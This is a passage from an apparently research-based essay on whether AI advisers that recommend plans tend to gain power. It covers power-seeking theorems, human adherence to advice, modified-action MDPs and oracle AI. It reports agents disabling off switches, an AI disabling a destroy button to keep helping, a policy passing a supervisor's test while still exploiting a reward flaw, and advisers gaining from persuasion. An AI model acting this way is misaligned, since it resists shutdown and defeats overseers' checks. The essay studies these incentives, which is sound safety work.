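In a contest, good advice can therefore reduce a rival's POWER without increasing the executor's. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The executor always plays rock, and the opponent plays at random. The executor's POWER is 0, since nothing beats a random player on average, while the opponent's is 1, since switching to paper would win every round. If the executor follows an adviser's recommendation to play at random too, the opponent's POWER falls to 0 and the executor's stays at 0. The post does not include this calculation.

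Stavrianos uses the term *power-scarcity* for the general idea that one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense. The proof covers constant-sum games, such as two firms bidding for one contract, but a company's dealings with its customers and staff are rarely constant-sum. Stavrianos suspects, but has not proved, that when all players have the same rewards, their total power reaches its maximum, which is the sum of every player's best case. There is no theorem for the cases in between.

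*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) concludes a series of forum posts that explores those cases by experiment. In the simplest setting, a human and an AI move around a grid of nine cells. The human learns the best policy for each goal while the AI moves at random, and the AI then learns its best response to the human's fixed policy. When the two had identical goals, they had identical POWER in every position. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

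Some of the conflict that the experiments find comes from their design. Each goal's rewards depend on both parties' positions, so each party has a stake in where the other stands. The human also never adapts to the AI. An adviser doesn't occupy a position on the grid, so the closest parallel is an advised organisation that replans quickly while its neighbours keep to their old habits. Neighbours who adapted would presumably lose less.

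*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to advice, in which an AI assists one user while a bystander does something else. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The paper measures influence by *empowerment*, which is how much information a person's actions carry about the state a few steps later. If the same thing happens whatever the bystander does, the bystander's empowerment is zero. The assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

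Their theorem gives a condition under which this must happen. If the assistant regularly picks actions that help the user and reduce the bystander's empowerment, and these losses outweigh any gains the bystander makes elsewhere, then the bystander loses empowerment overall. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the theorem doesn't establish how often such losses occur. To measure that, Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids in which boxes block people's way. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

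| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximize the user's empowerment | Trained to pursue the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants that enlarged the user's options did less damage than those that pursued the user's goal, and the difference was large when the assistants could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the other had already allowed for a bystander who moves at random. These results count against a direct link between one party gaining options and another losing them. They are less reassuring about advice, because an organisation that asks for a plan normally states a goal, so the right-hand column is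 the relevant one.

The reference assistant in these experiments acts at random, which makes the figures too high as a guide to advice. In one of the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it would never help the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it. The natural comparison for advice is with no advice, and by that standard leaving the box in place does not reduce the bystander's power.

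Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the user's reward.

### When the adviser gains

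An adviser gains options from a plan only if its later recommendations will still affect what happens. Adding one choice to the three-outcome example illustrates this. (The extension and its figures are not from the literature.) The adviser's first recommendation either continues the consultation or ends it. If the consultation continues, the adviser later names L, R1 or R2, and the executor goes there. If it ends, the executor gets no further guidance and ends up at L.

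Suppose that the adviser's goal concerns only where the executor ends up. Continuing keeps all three outcomes available, while ending leaves only L, so for every goal r

$$\max\{r(L),\,r(R1),\,r(R2)\}\;\ge\;r(L).$$

With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, continuing is strictly better in the four versions where L does not have the 10, and makes no difference in the other two. This argument does not use orbits or relabellings. It holds for each goal separately, including the adviser's actual goal, so doubts about counting goals do not affect it.

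Applying a power-seeking theorem to the same choice would instead involve states that record whether anyone still consults the adviser. L then splits into two outcomes, one with the adviser and one without, for a total of four. Ending the consultation leads only to L without the adviser. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and continuing is best in 18 of them.

Three quarters is a larger share than four out of six, but the two counts cover different goals. All 24 goals in the new count give different rewards to the two versions of L, although the executor's situation is the same in both. Six of them rank L with the adviser highest and so favour consultation for its own sake, while another six rank L without the adviser highest and so favour ending the consultation for its own sake. Consultation serves a purpose in the world only in the remaining 12, where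 R1 or R2 has the highest reward. The three-quarters figure is therefore informative only if advisers are likely to have goals about being consulted, which depends on whether developers score them on later consultations.

Handing over a complete contingency plan removes the advantage. If the adviser has written "go right, then choose R2" and the executor follows that plan, the executor reaches R2 with or without further contact. The table compares the three cases.

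| What the goal can reward | Goals counted | Continuing is better | No difference | Ending is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor's outcome | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The outcome and whether consultation continues | 24 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| The executor's outcome, with a complete plan already handed over | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The value of continued consultation therefore depends on what the written plan leaves out. In the earlier coin-toss example, the best fixed list averages 8 over the six versions of the goal with rewards of 10, 6 and 0. An adviser that plans from the start to be asked again after the toss earns 10 every time, and so does a plan with a single written branch. An adviser that cares only about the outcome has no reason to prefer either way of earning 10, so it has no reason to withhold the branch to remain needed.

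The advantage also depends on consultation taking no time or money. If it takes even a little of either, ending it becomes strictly better in the two versions where L is best, so continuing is better in four versions and worse in two. Staying in touch also gains nothing for an executor who would reach the best outcome without help, or for an adviser the executor no longer listens to.

In this example, ending the consultation lowers the adviser's POWER but not the executor's, if we treat recommendations as the adviser's actions and draw rewards independently and uniformly. The adviser's POWER is 3/4 during the consultation and 1/2 afterwards. The executor's POWER is 3/4 in both cases, because the definition assumes the best possible policy and the executor can go right without being told.

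### When human power is the objective

That verdict seems wrong for an executor who would in fact drift to L. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a different answer, because it is based on a model of how people actually behave. For each goal g that a person h might have, let $C_h^g(s)$ be the probability that h would attain it from state s, discounted for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

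so someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. In the consultation example, let each outcome be a possible goal and ignore discounting. An executor who drifts to L whatever they want has 0 bits, and one who can tell a reliable adviser what they want has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6. The adviser and the executor now lose together when the consultation ends.

Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems should maximize human power, measured in this way and added up over people and time. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they trained a simulated robot on an earlier version of the objective. In all five runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way, without knowing which cell of the grid the human wanted to reach. There was only one human on the grid, so no one else could lose power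 as a result.

Even this objective, which contains nothing about the AI's own survival, gives an AI a reason to protect itself. In a toy model from the 2026 paper, a person has more power with the AI's help than without it, and may press a button that pauses the AI or one that destroys it. The AI can disable either button. For most parameter values it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or depends too heavily on the AI's help. As in the consultation example, the incentive depends on how much worse the person would do alone, so an adviser that taught its users to manage without it would have less reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing such dependence by making the system assume a small probability that it will start to act at random, or even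 against human power.

Their work also addresses gains and losses between people. The total for a population is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for any k up to $2^{\xi}-1$, reducing one person from one bit to none cannot be offset by any gain to k others who also started with one bit. With ξ = 1, this means that no benefit to one such person can justify taking away another's last choice between two options. Benefits to two people can. If each of them goes from two options to four, the total is exactly what it was before, and any further gain makes the trade an improvement. (The paper does not work out this case.)

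These results follow from axioms that Heitzig and Potham chose because disempowerment was their main worry. The axioms determine how heavily one person's loss should weigh against another's gain, but not how often a plan trades one for the other. Heitzig and Potham did not study how far one person can affect another's power, which is what an advised organisation's neighbours would most need to know.

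An AI that increases human power may still gain more power than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that does research and reports all its findings, some of which only the system can understand. An adviser could gain power in the same way from a plan that sends new data back to it, as long as people keep consulting it.

Power can also concentrate among agents that share a goal. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that teams of AI agents trained only on a common task can become so dependent on one agent that its failure or hostility would ruin the result for all of them. An adviser that many organisations rely on could gain similar power, even if every plan it writes serves the organisation that asked for it.

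## When people follow only part of a plan or refuse it

So far we have assumed that the executor follows every plan exactly. Real people skip steps, fall back on old habits or refuse a plan. This affects which plan is best, because having two options is worth less to someone who may choose the wrong one.

### Advice mixed with habit

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, add two things to an MDP. The *baseline policy* is what the executor would do without advice. The *adherence level* q is the probability that the executor follows the recommendation at a given step instead of doing what they usually do. (They write θ for q.) The policy that people actually carry out is then a mixture:

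$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = q\,\pi_{\text{adv}} + (1-q)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

The adviser has to find the recommendation that makes this mixture do as well as possible. The problem turns out to be an ordinary MDP with different transition probabilities. Recommending action a in state s leads to the next state with probabilities

$$T'(\cdot\mid s,a)=q\,T(\cdot\mid s,a)+(1-q)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\,T(\cdot\mid s,a'),$$

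and the best policy for this *surrogate* MDP is the best advice. The reduction matters for the power-seeking theorems because they hold in any finite MDP that meets their conditions, including a surrogate one. It only remains to check whether the surrogate still has the required symmetries.

The advice that is best for an executor who follows it with probability q at each step is also best for someone who blends advice and habit in proportions that vary independently from step to step and average q. It is also best against an executor who deviates at the worst possible moments but always gives the advice a weight of at least q. If the adviser knows only that q lies in some range, it should plan for the lowest value. The model does not cover people who will accept only a limited number of changes to their current practice. For them, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even closely estimating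 how badly a given plan could turn out is computationally intractable in general.

Their main example has five states. From state 1, the executor can go to state 2 or state 3. State 3 leads to state 4, which gives a reward of 1 in every later period. State 2 gives a reward of 0.1, and from there the executor can go to state 4 or to state 5, where it loses 1 in every period forever. The baseline policy does well by going through state 3. It would also go from state 2 to state 5, but this mistake normally doesn't matter because the policy avoids state 2. State 2 could represent a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

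With perfect adherence, the best plan goes through state 2 to collect the extra 0.1 and then on to state 4. At a discount rate of 1/2, this plan is worth 0.55, compared with a baseline of 0.5 without advice. By the paper's formula, an executor who follows the plan half the time gets only 0.275, and one who follows it 90% of the time gets 0.455, which is still below the baseline. The plan beats the baseline only when the executor follows it more than 95% of the time (q > 0.95).

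Proposition 4.1 generalises this. For any q strictly between 0 and 1 and any number M, there is an MDP in which the plan that would be best under perfect adherence does at least M worse than no advice. The proof uses the same five states and lets the discount rate approach 1, so that a steady loss adds up over an ever longer future. The loss in this example still never exceeds half of what the baseline earns.

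In more realistic simulations, the losses were smaller and depended heavily on what people did by habit. When the baseline was never to repair a machine, ignoring partial adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return. In a simplified treatment problem, the loss was up to 6.52% if doctors habitually gave a low dose and almost nothing if they habitually gave a high one. Advice that takes q into account never does worse than the baseline.

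### How closely people follow advice

The value of q varies widely between settings. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer in which merchants overrode a program's recommendations 71.24% of the time. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), who analysed the experiment in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Judges complied more often in the first randomised field trial of a tool that assesses defendants' risk. Those who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts.

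Figures like this measure agreement, which can be much higher than q. A judge who would have released the defendant anyway agrees with a recommendation to release, even though it didn't influence the decision. If judges would have made the recommended decision half the time without the tool, 70% agreement implies that q is only 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when the advice matches what a person would usually do, nobody can tell from any data whether the person followed it.

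*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving people different advice at random. In South Korea, 400 employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio, and could then revise their choice. The average difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. In the mixture model this share equals q, because the baseline part is the same on average in both groups and cancels out. Overall, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did made about half of the suggested change. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect. The recommendations came from models that were current in spring 2024, so the 37% figure may be out of date, although participants knew only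 that an AI had produced the advice.

People seem more likely to follow personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 2,302 people in Britain had 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. The share was 62% even for the most severe problems. But these are self-reports, and 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice.

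How much people trust an adviser is a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Participants rated a chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. Yet they donated an average of £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. The chatbot may have had little effect because it recommended little that was new. When asked directly, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to advice that departed sharply from their own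 inclinations.

Adherence also depends on what the advice is. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants acted as competing sellers who could adopt a pricing algorithm and override its recommendations. They followed a recommended price of 4 between 50% and 79% of the time, but complied less often when the algorithm recommended a low price to punish a rival. Their deviations often prolonged these punishment phases beyond what the algorithm's rule prescribed, much as the executor in the five-state example gets stuck in a state it would have left by following the plan.

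### The three-outcome example with partial adherence

Suppose that the executor in the three-outcome example usually goes left, and would choose R1 if they ever found themselves in the room. Only the final outcome counts. (The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of refusal are not from the literature.)

Advising left brings the executor to L for certain. Advising right gets them into the room with probability q. Once they are there, the adviser can recommend R1, which they would choose anyway, or R2, which they reach only with probability q. Being in the room is therefore worth

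$$W=\max\{\,r(R1),\; q\,r(R2)+(1-q)\,r(R1)\,\}.$$

Advising right is worth (1 − q)r(L) + qW, which is more than r(L) exactly when W is more than r(L). The executor's habit at the start doesn't affect this comparison, but their habit in the room does, because it limits how much they can use the second door.

For any q below 1, every plan that starts by going right leads to a mixture that includes L, so the symmetry condition of Theorem 6.13 fails, as it did with the unreliable doors. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the theorem can no longer be used to prove the tendency, but the tendency may or may not still hold.

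The result still holds here in a weaker form. With independent uniform rewards, the average value of W is 1/2 + q/6. Since r(L) is uniform between 0 and 1, this is also the probability that advising right is optimal. That probability falls from 2/3 under perfect adherence towards 1/2 as people follow the advice less often. The next table shows the six versions of the goal with rewards of 10, 5 and 0.

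| Reward at L | Reward at R1 | Reward at R2 | Value of being in the room | Best first advice if q > 1/2 | Best first advice if q < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | left | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5q | left | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | right | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10q | right | left |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | right | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 + 5q | right | right |

The count is four to two when q is above 1/2 and three to three when q is below 1/2. Only the fourth row changes, because the second door is the only reason to go right in that row, and an executor who enters the room but then follows habit gets nothing.

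With this baseline, no orbit favours left, however small q is. If advising left is strictly better, then L must have a higher reward than R1. Swapping those two rewards makes "right, then R1" better than L, so the pairing argument from the 2021 proof still works. The argument depends on the executor reliably reaching one particular outcome in the room. If they picked a door at random whenever they ignored the advice, the guarantee for every orbit would fail. With rewards of 10, 6 and 0 and q below 1/5, left would be best in four of the six ways to assign those rewards. With uniform rewards, the probability that right is best would still be 1/2 + q/6, so right would again be favoured on average.

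An executor may not do what the adviser recommends. The table below uses uniform rewards and compares an executor who usually goes left with one who usually goes right. The values of q below 1 correspond to the judges' 70% agreement (read most generously), the pension experiment, and the merchants, who followed about 29% of recommendations.

| q | Probability that the advice is to go right | Probability of going right, if the habit is left | Probability of going right, if the habit is right |
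|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 62% | 43% | 73% |
| 0.37 | 56% | 21% | 84% |
| 0.29 | 55% | 16% | 87% |

At these levels of compliance, habit affects what people do more than advice does. An organisation that already keeps every option open will mostly go on doing so, even though an optimal adviser would sometimes tell it to stop.

### When the adviser can change adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the value of the best advice never falls as q rises (Proposition 4.3). They conclude that trying to make people more compliant is always beneficial. An adviser scored on outcomes therefore has an incentive to gain influence. Like the incentive to keep a consultation going, this one holds for each goal separately and does not depend on counting goals.

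The adviser's POWER rises as well. If recommendations are its actions and the executor's habits are left and then R1, a calculation with uniform rewards gives

$$\mathrm{POWER}=\frac12+\frac{q}{6}+\frac{q^2}{24}+\frac{q^3}{24}.$$

The adviser's power is 0.5 when people follow none of its advice, about 0.6 when they follow half and 0.75 when they follow all of it. A plan that leads people to follow more of the adviser's later advice therefore increases the adviser's power, even if their own options stay the same.

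Systems that plan for such effects already exist in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models a person who has physiotherapy exercises to do. The person plans optimally but discounts the future so steeply that quitting can look best. At each step, the AI can briefly make the person more patient, make the exercise feel less burdensome, or leave them alone. It gains reward when the person recovers, and loses reward when they give up and each time it intervenes. The best schedule differs from person to person. With a very impatient person who finds the exercise unpleasant, the AI intervenes only just before the goal, but with one who minds it less, it intervenes from the start. The person in this model shares the AI's goal and so wants to adhere more, but the mathematics would be the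 same if they did not.

A more modest response is to recommend something people are more likely to do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to adherence levels that depend on the recommended action, and the reduction to a surrogate MDP still works. They also cite a study at Alibaba's warehouses, where the company changed its recommendations for orders that workers were likely to pack in a different box. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

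### Refusing the plan

People can also reject a written plan before anything happens, which is harder with a system that acts. Suppose they carry out accepted plans exactly and accept every plan that goes left, but with probability v they reject a plan that goes right and fall back on L.

If the best outcome under a goal is R1 or R2, the adviser recommends going right, and the executor ends up there with probability 1 − v. If v is below 1/2, right is then the likelier result, so the combined system of adviser and reviewers remains retargetable towards the right, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies with the same factor of 2 as before. If v is 1/2 or more, no goal makes right likelier than L. The adviser's recommendation still depends on its goal as before, but the outcome of the whole system does not depend on that goal enough for the theorem to apply.

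The probability of going right, averaged over the six versions of the goal with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, is 2(1 − v)/3, which drops below one half once v exceeds 1/4. When v is between 1/4 and 1/2, going right is still the more likely result for most of the goals, but L is more likely when averaged over all six.

The possibility of refusal does not discourage the adviser from proposing to go right, because a rejected plan leads to L, the same outcome as advising left. But refusal can change which plan the adviser recommends if people reject some plans more often than others. Suppose the rewards at L, R1 and R2 are 0, 5 and 10, and people reject plans for R1 10% of the time and plans for R2 60% of the time. Recommending R1 is then worth 4.5 and recommending R2 only 4, so the adviser recommends R1. People can therefore improve the plans they receive, provided that they more often reject the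 plans that would actually do more harm.

Rejecting plans reduces what the executor gets on average. If people accept every plan, the executor always gets 10. With v = 1/2, the average over the six versions falls to 7.5, because in four of them half of the best plans never go ahead. Refusal also helps only if the fallback is safe. A company that rejects a restructuring plan usually carries on as before, so reading L as shutdown can make the fallback look safer than it is. If carrying on means accumulating resources and options, the company will still tend to do so after rejecting the adviser's plans.

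### What reviewers have to recognise

The calculation assumes that reviewers can tell which plans go right. In a three-outcome example, the first word of the plan makes this obvious. In a real plan, the steps that secure options may look like ordinary preparation, such as signing a longer lease or keeping a supplier on retainer. To recognise these steps as a problem, a reviewer has to judge what the executor could do afterwards and who else would lose options. Reviewers who cannot tell the plans apart could reach v = 1/2 only by rejecting half of all plans, good and bad.

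An overall rejection rate is therefore weak evidence about v. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool reject 39% of the plans the AI presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This suggests that people examine plans. But users may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or they want a different design, so the 39% does not show how often they would reject a dangerous one.

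Anthropic's direct test of recognition covered only single actions. During a coding study, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If people rejected plans that go right at the overall rate of 13.6%, the average probability of going right in the three-outcome example would fall only from 67% to 58%. The comparison is rough because the testers were not working on their own projects and people pay more attention to a plan than to the fiftieth permission request. Anthropic also published the figures to support a switch from manual approval to an automated check.

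Other studies suggest that human review can fail when recommendations are wrong, which is when review matters most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice become less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This is a particular worry for reviewing plans, because not knowing what a plan would lead to is often the right reason to stop it.

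Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also describes child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose judgment reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the rates at which the office took up cases involving Black and white children was 20% with the algorithm alone and 9% with the workers' decisions. *Man and machine* finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, and describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. Those judges seem to have made better use of information that the tool lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The merchants probably succeeded with growing products for a similar reason.

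Human review works best when reviewers know something relevant that the adviser does not. They may well know more about how a plan would affect their neighbours or staff, but they are less likely to know more about which options it would open up ten steps later, because they asked the adviser to work that out.

### Whether training teaches an adviser to anticipate overrides

Whether an adviser takes overrides into account depends on how its developers trained it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study *modified-action MDPs*, which add to an ordinary MDP the probability $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ that action a actually happens in state s when the system's policy is π. The modification could come from a supervisor's veto, a damaged motor or an executor's habits. The probability can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a reviewer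 who reads the full plan before deciding.

Proposition 1 concerns systems that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward. Such a system finds the best policy for the environment with the modifications included. It therefore has an incentive to avoid overrides that reduce its reward, either by steering towards situations where they are rarer or by adjusting the policy to trigger fewer of them.

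Proposition 2 concerns systems that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a being carried out in state s, followed by the best possible actions. $P_A$ does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modifications. Such a system behaves as though everyone will do exactly what it recommends, and it has no incentive to get around the people who override it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges to this solution if every action in every state happens infinitely often during training. This condition is a limitation for advice, because an action that reviewers always block never happens.

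Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms. In one environment, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky on its way to a goal, but many of its moves were then random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa (plans for the actions it intends to take) | no | yes |
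| Empirical Sarsa (plans for the actions that will actually happen) | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies (searches directly for high reward) | yes | no |

No algorithm behaved well in both cases. An agent that ignores modifications to its actions leaves the off switch working, but it also fails to avoid damage to its control over its own actions.

In a third environment, agents could exploit a flaw in the reward function, but a supervisor tested each policy in simulation before letting it act. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw openly, and the supervisor stopped them every time. Evolution strategies scored highest, with a policy that passed the test but still exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring agents arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

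The same conflict arises with advice. The adherence-aware adviser of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet maximizes total reward in a modified-action MDP in which the executor's habit modifies the actions, so Proposition 1 applies to it. It gives better advice to people who follow only part of a plan, and for the same reason its objective depends on how often they override it. An adviser that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation avoids this dependence, but it would also recommend the detour through state 2 to an executor who follows half of the plan and ends up worse off than with no advice. In the three-outcome example with uniform rewards, it recommends going right with probability 2/3 whatever the value of q.

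Developers can get either kind of behaviour from the same algorithm, depending on what they record. Q-learning ignores overrides when they record the action that people actually took. If they record only what the system recommended and what happened next, the algorithm treats overrides as part of the environment and learns to plan around them.

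## What the adviser is scored on

So far, the adviser's score has nearly always depended on the outcome the executor reaches. Developers can also score an adviser on the plan alone, on readers' opinion of it, or on whether an answer is true. The choice affects whether recommended plans gain power for the people who follow them and whether the adviser has an incentive to influence its readers, and one can be true without the other.

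### Four objectives

Write m for the adviser's text and r for a goal over outcomes in the world. There are four objectives to distinguish:

- *Plan value* is how good the outcome would be if people carried out m exactly, or $\mathbb{E}[r \mid m \text{ carried out}]$.
- *Message value* is how good the outcome is once people have received m, or $\mathbb{E}[r \mid m \text{ received}]$. It includes everything they then do, such as rejecting the plan or misreading it.
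- *Approval* is how highly people rate m when they read it.
- *Accuracy* is how close an answer comes to the truth.

An adviser that maximizes plan value has whatever tendency the theorems establish for perfect execution. In the three-outcome example, the rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and the adviser recommends going right in four of them. It has no incentive to make the text persuasive, because its plans are scored as if people will follow them.

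Message value adds that incentive. Suppose the executor goes left without advice and accepts every plan to go left. They accept a plainly worded plan to go right half the time and a one-sided version 90% of the time. (These figures are illustrative and not from the literature.) When the best outcome is on the right and L is worth 5, plain wording averages 7.5 and one-sided wording averages 9.5. When L is worth 0, the averages are 5 and 9. One-sided wording scores higher in the four versions where going right is best and makes no difference in the other two.

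If the executor habitually went right and chose R1 instead, the adviser would gain from persuasion when the best outcome is L or R2. An adviser that maximizes message value gains from persuasion whenever its readers' inclinations differ from what the goal requires, even if the goal doesn't favour keeping options open.

If developers train an adviser on what happened after people read its plans, they score it on message value by default. Scoring it on plan value takes more work, because something has to simulate each plan being carried out in full. Even then, the best plan may include continuing to consult the adviser, if that improves the outcome.

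### Scores that end with the answer

Approval can depend only on the text of the plan. Readers rate the plan, the adviser gets its reward, and nothing that happens afterwards changes that reward. Modelled as an MDP, this is a single choice in which each text leads to its own terminal state. No text leaves the adviser with more options than any other, so the theorems imply nothing about power in this case.

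One can still count goals over texts, but the result depends on how many ways each recommendation can be worded. Suppose the adviser has one way to recommend R1, one way to recommend R2 and four ways to recommend "go left". If all six texts receive different ratings, a "go left" text is rated highest in two-thirds of the possible ways to assign those ratings, even though the executor's options haven't changed.

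Real raters don't assign ratings at random. If they judge plans by the expected outcome, and judge well, approval ranks plans in the same order as plan value, and going right wins in four of the six versions. Raters' tastes can strengthen or reverse this result. If they add more than 5 points to any plan that keeps options open, going right wins in all six. If they distrust such plans and subtract between 5 and 10 points, going left wins in four. None of these counts is from the literature. When the adviser is scored on approval, whether its plans gain power therefore depends on what raters like, and many readers of a business plan would count flexibility in its favour.

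Accuracy is just as harmless when an answer cannot affect its own truth, as with the question of whether a number is prime. Forecasts can affect their own truth if people act on them before anyone checks them. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes raise the concern that an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, may be able to improve its score for predictive accuracy by changing what happens.

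### The dispute over tools and oracles

The difference between plan value and message value is part of an older argument about whether systems that only answer questions are safe. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a "tool" that would calculate which action would maximize some quantity, then show people the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky compared it to Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car.

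The calculation in this proposal ranks actions by their plan value, meaning what would happen if someone took them. Karnofsky was therefore right that such a system needs no incentive to get its plans adopted. But the plans could still gain power for whoever follows them.

In part of his reply, published the following month, Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how the tool would present its results. An ambitious plan has too many consequences to list, so the system must select the ones people would consider important, which requires a good model of what people care about. The presentation therefore needs an objective too. If developers select explanations for their effect on readers, they reintroduce message value, even though the underlying calculation uses plan value.

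Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* identifies two ways a powerful tool could go wrong. Its search might find a solution that meets the formal criterion in a way nobody intended, or the search process might itself begin to plan, for instance by acquiring more computing power. The first problem is in the answer itself and can occur under plan value. The second concerns how the system finds an answer, so it can occur under any of the four objectives if the search is powerful enough. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had already concluded that even an AI confined to answering questions presents considerable challenges.

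A forum post goes further and offers a proof. aiiixiii (2020), in *A Proof Against Oracle AI*, argues that a superintelligent oracle would be dangerous even if it could only answer yes or no:

1. The oracle maximizes some function, and for a while it answers correctly to gain people's trust.
2. At some point it knows the best procedure for maximizing that function.
3. The procedure is finite, so a string of zeros and ones can encode it.
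4. Yes-or-no answers can convey any such string, through questions like "is the first bit 1?"
5. People who trust the oracle act on its answers and end up carrying out the procedure.

The third step is correct. The fourth works only if people ask for the bits one at a time and decode them. At eight bits per character, a plan of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 questions. If people ask about other things, their questions determine what each answer means, and a string hidden in the record doesn't affect anyone who isn't looking for it. A more serious possibility is that an oracle might steer people with misleading answers to ordinary questions, but the proof does not establish this.

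The argument depends mostly on its first step, which assumes a function of what people do after many answers. This amounts to message value over a long period. An oracle scored on each answer separately, and not on anything that happens later, has no reason to begin the procedure. So the argument is a good reason not to rely on a narrow output channel when the objective is harmful, but it doesn't rule out oracles with other objectives.

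### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assume that some answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would prefer release to anything else. They then change the reward so that the oracle gains nothing from being released.

With some small probability, an *erasure* hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value F and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer o came. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

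$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

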